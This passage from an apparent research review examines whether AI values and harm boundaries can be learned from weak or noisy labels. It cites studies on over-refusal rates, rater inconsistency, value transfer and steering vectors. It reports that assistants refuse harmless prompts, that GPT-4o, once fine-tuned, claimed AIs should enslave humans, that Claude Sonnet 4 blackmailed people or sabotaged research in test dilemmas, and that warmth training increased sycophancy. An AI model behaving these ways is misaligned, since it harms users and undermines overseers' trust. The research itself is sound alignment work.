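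That is weaker evidence for a single concept of harm than it looks, because each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts and ten safe prompts from Alpaca. The shared direction may partly represent how Alpaca prompts differ from other prompts. The highest-scoring words for "weapon" included "Halifax" and "the", which also ranked near the top for "data theft". On new datasets, average accuracy fell from about 90% to between 60% and 65%. In a post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions can vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more uniform.

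A shared direction would not put all harmful requests in one cluster. Requests about weapons and requests about scams could both lie on the harmful side of a boundary and still be far apart. If raters fail to recognise a new kind of scam, a vote within the cluster of those scams will reproduce their mistake. A linear learner that has found the shared direction from weapons requests could still classify the scams correctly, but only if the wrong labels on scams do not pull it away from that direction.

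### Borderline requests and the missing gap

The cluster assumption also requires few requests near the boundary. If the scores in Llorente-Saguer's study follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.982 means their centres are about three standard deviations apart. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the density halfway between the centres would then be about a third lower than at the centres. Under the same assumptions, the density dips between the centres only if they are more than 2 standard deviations apart. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros measured this distance directly for self-harm. They found 0.7 to 1.3 standard deviations on X-Sensitive, which is too little for a dip, and 1.2 to 2.1 on the clearer dataset, where only the top of the range is enough.

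AdvBench and Alpaca are favourable cases because they contain mostly clear examples. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) designed *PluriHarms* to cover the whole range. They had a language model write eleven versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from harmless to unmistakably harmful, and selected 150 of the results. A hundred people then rated every prompt from 0 to 100. Average ratings rose with the intended level of harm (a rank correlation of 0.59), and people disagreed most about prompts from the middle of the range up to fairly high levels. One such prompt asked what the academic literature documents about self-harm, information that could help a researcher or endanger someone in crisis.

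These ratings show that harm can vary by degrees, with no obvious place for the boundary. They do not show how common borderline requests are in everyday use, because Li and colleagues deliberately took 64% of their prompts from the three middle levels. If such requests are rare, the boundary would run through a sparse region, but a learner would also have few examples to help locate it exactly.

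Some requests can't be labeled harmful or harmless by themselves, because the label depends on the conversation. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 scenarios, such as a sociology debate or a game set in a magical world, with 20 prompts each. Every prompt is safe within its scenario, but many would be unsafe alone. A learner that sees only the prompt has to give it the same label with or without the scenario. Including the scenario makes the inputs different, but a learner that focuses on the alarming part may still place them close together. The assistants often failed to use the context. DeepSeek-R1 answered a little over 60% of the prompts in full, and Qwen2-VL refused about 70%.

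### Small edits that reverse the label

Expansion requires neighbouring inputs to share a true label. If "neighbouring" means similarly worded, neighbouring inputs often differ in harmfulness. In another test by Yuan and colleagues, "strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights" becomes unsafe when the last words change to "a person". A learner trained to give both versions the same label would get one of them wrong.

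Assistants make mistakes of this kind, called over-refusal, when they refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. On Yuan and colleagues' 340 safe prompts, refusal rates, including partial refusals, were 4% for DeepSeek-R1, 5% for Llama-3.3, 21% for DeepSeek-Coder and 27% for Qwen2-VL. (The paper's text gives 57% for Qwen2-VL, but that matches the model's figure for role-playing prompts alone.) None of the four refused to define dangerous things, such as the chemical composition of a nerve gas. Qwen2-VL refused 48% of questions about historical events such as massacres.

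Edits that preserve the meaning are more useful. Zhang and colleagues replaced one word in each of a set of harmless prompts that assistants had refused, using a less alarming synonym. Across eight assistants, this lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. If refusals are the weak labels, the edited prompts are the kind of neighbours that expansion requires. But even a drop of 28 points probably left most of the wrong labels in place.

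An assistant may react to an alarming word because the word changes what the prompt seems to ask for. Zhang and colleagues added the words with the strongest effect to the end of 20 harmless prompts that one assistant almost never refused, and the refusal rate was 37 points higher than with neutral words. In nearly all the refusals, the assistant treated the added word as part of the request. A researcher therefore cannot assume that adding such a word preserves the prompt's true label.

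### Which labelling errors are random

People's harm ratings also depend on wording. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found three pairs of prompts in the PluriHarms data that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

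Averaging over many raters removes most of these errors if each rater reacts to different words, but not if most raters find the same technical phrasing reassuring. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower, and that excluding them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The lower scores aren't necessarily wrong, because someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, and scores near the top of the scale have less room to vary.

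Some disagreement reflects differences between raters rather than error. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse tended to rate prompts as more harmful, and more educated people tended to rate them as less harmful. These traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when combinations of traits were included. The content of the prompts explained 27%, and physical and immediate dangers raised ratings much more than psychological or social harm did. A learner trained on these ratings would probably learn to give physical and immediate dangers the same priority, whether or not people would endorse it on reflection.

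Judging an assistant's response may be easier than judging a request. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated responses on a five-point scale, and their agreement was about 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were about whether a response was a refusal or a harmless answer, though the raters could still share a mistake where they agreed.

A small example shows how much the type of error matters for finding a harm direction. Suppose 50 of 100 requests are harmful, and alarming words appear in 35 of the harmful requests and 15 of the harmless ones. The learner represents harm and alarming words as two separate features, each +1 or −1. It finds its direction by subtracting the average representation of requests labelled harmless from the average representation of those labelled harmful.

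With correct labels, the direction has a weight of 2 on harm and 0.8 on alarming words. If a random 30% of labels are wrong, both weights shrink on average to 40% of their size, or 0.8 and 0.32. The direction stays the same, and with a threshold of zero the learner classifies every request correctly. If the supervisor instead labels a request harmful exactly when it contains alarming words, it is still wrong 30% of the time, but the weights become 0.8 on harm and 2 on alarming words, and the learner copies all of the supervisor's mistakes.

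Those 30 requests, whose wording doesn't match their harmfulness, are the ones that need correct labels. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained a model on pairs of this kind, which share a topic but differ in what the user wants. One request might ask for a factual explanation of a political event and the other for propaganda about it. Adding such pairs sharply reduced refusals of harmless political requests near the boundary, while the model continued to refuse most harmful ones. Someone first had to decide whether each request was harmful or harmless.

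## Many values at once: do they share a structure a learner can find?

People want an assistant to be honest and harmless, respect users' choices, admit uncertainty and treat third parties fairly. Deciding borderline cases by hand for every value would take far more correct labels than anyone is likely to collect. If these values share a structure, a learner would also learn something about the others from labels for the ones people can judge reliably.

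### Sixty-six values, trained one at a time

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on single values and measured the effect on the others. They drew 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. These include giving honest feedback on creative work even when praise would be easier, and refusing to help anyone get around constitutional limits on power.

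For 49 of these values, they trained four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters in two ways. One method used 4,000 pairs of responses to train the model to prefer the one that fitted the value better. The other used 5,000 example responses that followed the value.

Each trained model then faced scenarios in which two values recommended different actions. In one, a gardener demands a definite yes or no about pruning roses before a frost, although the advice he has read conflicts. A separate language model judged how well each response fitted the values at stake. Let *a* be a model's average score on value *v*<sub>2</sub>, between 0 and 1, before training on value *v*<sub>1</sub>, and *a′* its score afterwards. The generalization score is

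$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2ex]\dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

If training on honest feedback raises a model's score for admitting uncertainty from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half of the remaining gap and *G* is 0.5. If the score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, *G* is −0.5.

Training on a value closed an average of 26% to 42% of the gap for that value, but it also changed other values considerably. For one of the Qwen models, trained on pairs, the average *G* was 0.33 for the trained value, and the average size of the change in other values was 0.18. The largest fall was 0.79, so training on one value removed most of the model's adherence to another.

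### What a correlation of 0.45 leaves unexplained

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these side effects before training. They first measured how similar the values' written definitions were, using vectors from a model like SentenceBERT. The rank correlation between this similarity and *G* was only 0.05.

Their best methods used the model's activations. For each value, they had the untrained model write responses that supported the value and responses that opposed it. The difference between the average activations for the two sets is a direction called a persona vector. The cosine similarity between two values' persona vectors correlated with *G* at about 0.45. Comparing the text of the responses, using the same text model as before, worked better than comparing definitions but worse than comparing activations. So examples of a value in practice contain information about transfer that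 its definition lacks.

No measure of similarity could have reached a correlation of 1, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one value may help a second more than training on the second helps the first. Liu and colleagues estimated the highest possible correlation at 0.89 by comparing each table of scores with a symmetrical version of itself.

Based on the squared correlations, similarity between activations accounts for roughly 20% of the variation in the ranking of *G*, while a perfect symmetrical measure would account for roughly 79%. Suppose someone takes two pairs of values and guesses that training will transfer better within the pair with more similar activations. If similarity and transfer jointly follow a bell curve, this guess is right about 65% of the time, compared with 52% using definitions and 86% using a perfect symmetrical measure. Similarity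 between activations can therefore help decide which side effects to test for first, but it isn't accurate enough to replace the tests.

The models largely agreed on which values resemble one another. Across the eight combinations of model and training method, the similarity tables had an average correlation of 0.84 with each other. The generalization scores themselves had an average correlation of 0.76, but this average hides a large difference. When two models trained by the same method, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.94. When the methods differed, it was between 0.58 and 0.69, even for the same underlying model. How people teach a value therefore seems to affect its side effects more than which of these models they teach. (The two methods also used different data, which may account for part of this.)

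Agreement between the four models is limited evidence that values have a natural structure, because all four learned from large amounts of human text and the same language model judged every scenario. The models could agree because they share a view of values that people would reject on reflection.

Liu and colleagues also trained models on 64 random sets of six values. They measured a set's coherence by the average similarity of its six directions. To test each model, they put a response that violated the set into the conversation, had the user write "Tell me more", and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models trained on more coherent sets did so more often (a correlation of 0.43), while similarity between the values' definitions predicted little (0.12). Related values may reinforce each other, or the model may just get more practice, because six similar values amount to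 12,000 examples of nearly the same lesson. In either case, a developer could make a set more coherent by leaving out a value that people care about.

Finally, they sorted 266 values from real conversations with Claude into four groups, named attunement, rigor, stewardship and integrity. This grouping matched the generalization scores better than two existing classifications did. But the cluster assumption is about groups of inputs, so a good grouping of values doesn't show that it holds. Two closely related values can each have a boundary that runs through a dense region of requests.

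### Six moral foundations

A study of much smaller models suggests that some of this shared structure comes from pretraining. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into six kinds: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each one, he trained a linear probe to distinguish sentences about that concern from neutral sentences matched for topic and structure.

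In a model with about 1 billion parameters, the six directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26. Six probes trained in the same way for non-moral properties, such as tense and formality, had an average similarity of 0.013. The moral directions therefore have something in common, but they are far from identical. The shared part appeared early in pretraining, within the first few thousand steps.

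This structure may not be specifically moral. Sentences about cruelty or betrayal are also emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would separate emotion from morality. The probes also detect only that a sentence raises a question of care or loyalty, not what is right or wrong, which a learner would need to know to correct its supervisor.

The six directions do not fully account for dilemmas, such as that of a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of the 15 pairs of foundations and measured how much of the dilemma's direction lay in the plane spanned by its two component directions. About 12% did, compared with 4% for planes spanned by unrelated foundations. He takes the remaining 88% to represent the conflict itself, but some of it is probably noise, because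 each probe estimated a direction in 2,048 dimensions from 16 pairs of sentences. Still, if models represent conflicts separately, labels on simple cases of care and authority would not determine what a learner does when the two conflict.

The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and the other three form another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this grouping, but his test could not have produced a statistically significant result with only six directions.

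### When the average direction is wrong for a particular case

If a value corresponds to one direction, moving a model's activations along it should strengthen the value in every answer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested this on 36 kinds of behaviour in Llama 2-7B-Chat. One was short-sightedness, with questions such as whether to take $10 now or $100 after a week.

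For each of 250 questions, he subtracted the model's activations for the patient answer from those for the short-sighted one, then averaged the differences. Adding this average to the model's activations is called steering. For many behaviours, steering worked on average but pushed some answers the wrong way, and for some behaviours it hardly worked.

Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. Suppose a behaviour corresponds to a shift to the right on two thirds of questions and an equal shift to the left on the rest. The average shift still points right but is only a third as long, and following it worsens the results on the questions that need a shift to the left. A learner that represents a value this way has no single direction for weak labels to identify.

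Steering was also more reliable when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the steering direction. For the least reliable behaviours, they overlapped heavily. Braun found that other linear classifiers could separate even these, but he tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations he had trained them on. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear rule can almost always fit any labelling of 1,000 points, so this result is not evidence that the two kinds of answer are separable in general. His experiments cover only one fairly old model.

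### Transfer for worse and for better

Even without a single direction, training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior broadly. In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no warning to the user. On a selection of unrelated questions, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the training examples kept the same code but gave the user a legitimate reason to ask for it, such as a security class, so the model must have learned something about the intention behind the code.

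Training a model on a desirable value can also do damage. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), cited by Liu and colleagues, trained models to be warmer and more empathetic. The models made substantially more factual errors and became more likely to agree with users who were wrong. A supervisor whose labels reward kindness may therefore make a model less honest without ever labelling an honest answer as bad.

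Transfer can also be useful. Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, trained models on 66 statements about personality, none of which mentioned a harmful request. The models learned to agree with statements such as "I choose words with care" and to disagree with statements expressing malice or flattery. During training, an algorithm disturbed the models' activations to provoke wrong answers, so that the models learned to answer correctly despite the disturbance. On collections of harmful requests, a Llama 3 model's error rate fell from 6.9% to 2.6%.

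This does not show that the model learned a better boundary between harmful and harmless requests, because it refused 97.3% of a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. In a control with the traits reversed, one method of attack succeeded 38% of the time, up from 26% for the original model, but the success rate of another fell from 25% to 3%, the same drop as with the intended traits. Some of the protection may therefore come from the training procedure rather than from good character.

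*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of training data more directly. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Before extra training, the model did so in 22% of cases.

| Extra training data | Size (tokens, or pieces of words) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
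| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action had little effect, although they closely resembled the test. Explaining the reasons had a much larger effect. Conversations in which the user had to act and the model only advised worked as well as 28 times as much test-like data.

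Training on advice also transferred further than training on test-like dilemmas. The two models did equally well on the original test, but in separate automated audits, training on the dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice itself, so in this experiment the supervisor was no stronger than the learner. It finished by rewriting each response using the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%. Apparently, a model can write examples that reflect a value better than its usual behaviour does, and then learn from them. But people wrote the constitution, so they set the standard for which examples were better.

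Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on invented documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on a large collection of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The texts carry no labels and look like pretraining data, but the researchers decided in advance what conduct the stories would praise, so the texts are not unlabeled data in the ordinary sense.

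These gains have not solved the general problem. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He leads research at the same company and had access to much later models. His account is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that some training fixed one test and little else.

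Fixes carry over more dependably when someone can measure the failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each of the ten problems already had public tests.

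### Do values have a shape to learn?

These experiments bear on an older disagreement about whether values have a pattern that a learner could find. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason for optimism. It holds that much of the world can be summarised in a few quantities, and that very different learners will converge on the same summaries because they are useful for prediction. For example, a container of gas has an enormous number of molecules, but a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, capture almost everything that matters about it from a distance. If human values are built from such concepts, a model trained only to predict may already contain them, and a few imperfect labels could be enough to pick them out.

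The correlation of 0.84 between models fits this hypothesis, but comparing learners with very different experience would test it better. The hypothesis also leaves open which concept a learner would find, because "what people approve of" may be just as natural a summary as "what is good for people".

One reason for pessimism is Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument in *Value Is Fragile* (2009) that human value has many parts and no short description, and that leaving out a single part can destroy nearly everything people care about. In his example, a powerful agent with every human value except a taste for novelty might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

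This argument concerns what happens when an agent pursues its values to the extreme. Values may still be learnable, since networks easily recognise people's faces, which have no short description either. But the argument undermines average accuracy as a measure of success. Suppose a good outcome requires ten things, and its value is the product of ten scores between 0 and 1. A learner that scores 1 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth averages 0.9 but produces an outcome worth nothing. Weak-to-strong experiments report averages, so a learner could recover most of the performance gap and still fail in this way.

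Philosophers have argued about whether there is a pattern to find. In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), John McDowell suggested that the actions we call "courageous" or "kind", words that both describe and evaluate, may have nothing in common that someone could recognise without sharing the outlook behind the word. Kindness might mean telling a friend the truth one day and keeping quiet the next. If so, an outsider who knew only the physical and psychological facts could memorise a list of kind acts but would not know how to continue it. Philosophers call this the shapelessness of evaluative concepts.

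Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people learn words like "kind" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, largely in agreement with one another. They argued that no finite set of examples could teach anyone to do this if kind acts had nothing in common descriptively. They concluded that there must be a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

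A defender of McDowell can answer that people do recognise a pattern, but only because they already care about the right things. Language models learn from text written by people who share those concerns, so they aren't outsiders in McDowell's sense. But a model's activations are only numbers, and if a rule based on those numbers applies "kind" correctly to new cases, then some descriptive pattern exists for those cases, though it may be far too complicated to write down.

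Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, their argument establishes less than the earlier theorems require. Verdicts can follow a pattern without forming clusters, and rewording the description of an act or changing a small detail of the act can still reverse the verdict. The argument also relies on agreement about new cases, so it is strongest where people already agree. It cannot show that there is one correct way to extend the pattern to cases where they disagree.

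### When annotators are evenly divided

Suppose 52% of people consider a certain kind of request harmful and 48% do not. A learner that predicts a randomly chosen person's verdict can be right at most 52% of the time. If the supervisor manages 51% and the learner 51.5%, the learner has recovered half of the performance gap, or half a percentage point. Such ceilings may partly explain the weak results on reward modelling, though nobody has measured how much they contribute.

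In such a case, "surpassing the supervisor" can mean finding the majority verdict more reliably than any one rater does. As with votes within a cluster, this takes many more labels when opinion is nearly even. For 95% confidence, 38 independent raters are enough to identify a majority of 70%, but a majority of 52% takes about 3,750. The verdict may also depend on who took part. If 80% of one community and 20% of another call a request harmful, a sample with 55% from the first community gives a 53% majority for "harmful", and one with 45% gives a 53% majority against. A learner cannot tell which mixture is right from more unlabeled requests.

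A learner could instead predict how raters will divide. In the 52-to-48 case, using one rater's yes-or-no verdict to forecast another's gives an average squared error of about 0.50, while a forecast of 0.52 gives about 0.25. By pooling similar requests, a learner can therefore estimate how people divide much better than any of its supervisors can, though it is hardly more accurate about individual verdicts. The assistant still has to answer or refuse the request, and the forecast does not determine which it should do.

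The most ambitious meaning is that the learner finds the verdict people would reach with more information or after careful thought. The weak labels would then be evidence about a target that nobody has observed. More information or thought would probably settle some disputes, such as one where half the raters had misread a technical term. Others might remain because the raters weigh freedom and safety differently. A learner can't tell these two kinds of dispute apart from labels alone, and if the second kind has no correct answer, the learner can't be more accurate than its supervisor about it.

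### Many requirements instead of one label

People who disagree about a general value can sometimes agree on specific limits. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) build on this idea in *Alignment via Generalization*, a theory that replaces the single objective with many requirements. Each requirement has a loss function ℓ, a distribution of situations *D* and a threshold τ for acceptable loss. One requirement might be that an assistant helps with at most 1% of requests to poison someone, and another that it refuses at most 2% of harmless questions about mushrooms.

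They assume that the requirements themselves come from a distribution *T*. In what they call Aligned-PAC learning (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard framework for proving that a learner will do well on new data), the aim is to find a rule *h* that minimises

$$\mathbb{P}_{(\ell,D,\tau)\sim T}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell(h,x)] > \tau\,\Big]$$

The measure here is the probability of failing a randomly drawn requirement. Because each requirement has its own threshold, extra success on one cannot make up for failure on another. If two requirements each allow 5% errors, a system with 0% errors on the first and 9% on the second averages an acceptable 4.5% but fails the second. Separate thresholds address part of Yudkowsky's worry, provided that someone has included the value that would otherwise be missing.

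Alignment then becomes a question of generalization, namely whether a system that has met the requirements used in training also meets new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that a fairly small test can answer this for a finished system. The tester draws 120 new requirements from *T*, checks the system on 35 fresh examples of each, and accepts it only if its error rate is within the threshold on all 120. If the system exceeds the threshold by more than 10 percentage points on over 5% of all requirements, it has at most a 5% chance of passing. The test takes 4,200 examples, however large or complicated the system is.

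Their method for meeting the training requirements works in rounds. Each round trains a model, checks which requirements it violates and gives those more weight in the next round. The final system picks one of the models at random each time it acts. The proof assumes that some single rule satisfies almost every requirement with room to spare. In scenarios like those of Liu and colleagues, where every action favours one value over another, no rule can favour both values every time. If each value only has to be favoured in at least 40% of such conflicts, a rule that splits them evenly meets both requirements with 10 percentage points to spare. People may not accept that compromise for a value such as never helping with murder. For 66 requirements with 10 percentage points to spare, the proof's bound is about 23,000 rounds, although practical methods might need far fewer.

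Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when a system trained to meet some requirements will also meet new ones. Liu and colleagues' generalization scores measure this with one value as the training requirement and the others as new ones. The scores vary widely from one pair of values to another, and no current theory predicts them.

The test also depends on who writes and scores the requirements. If a rater who trusts a confident tone decides whether each answer was honest, the system can pass all 120 requirements and still have the rater's bias. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI could propose requirements that people have overlooked, but they warn that it might share blind spots with the system under test. A requirement that neither people nor the AI proposes has zero probability under *T*, so a larger sample will never include it.
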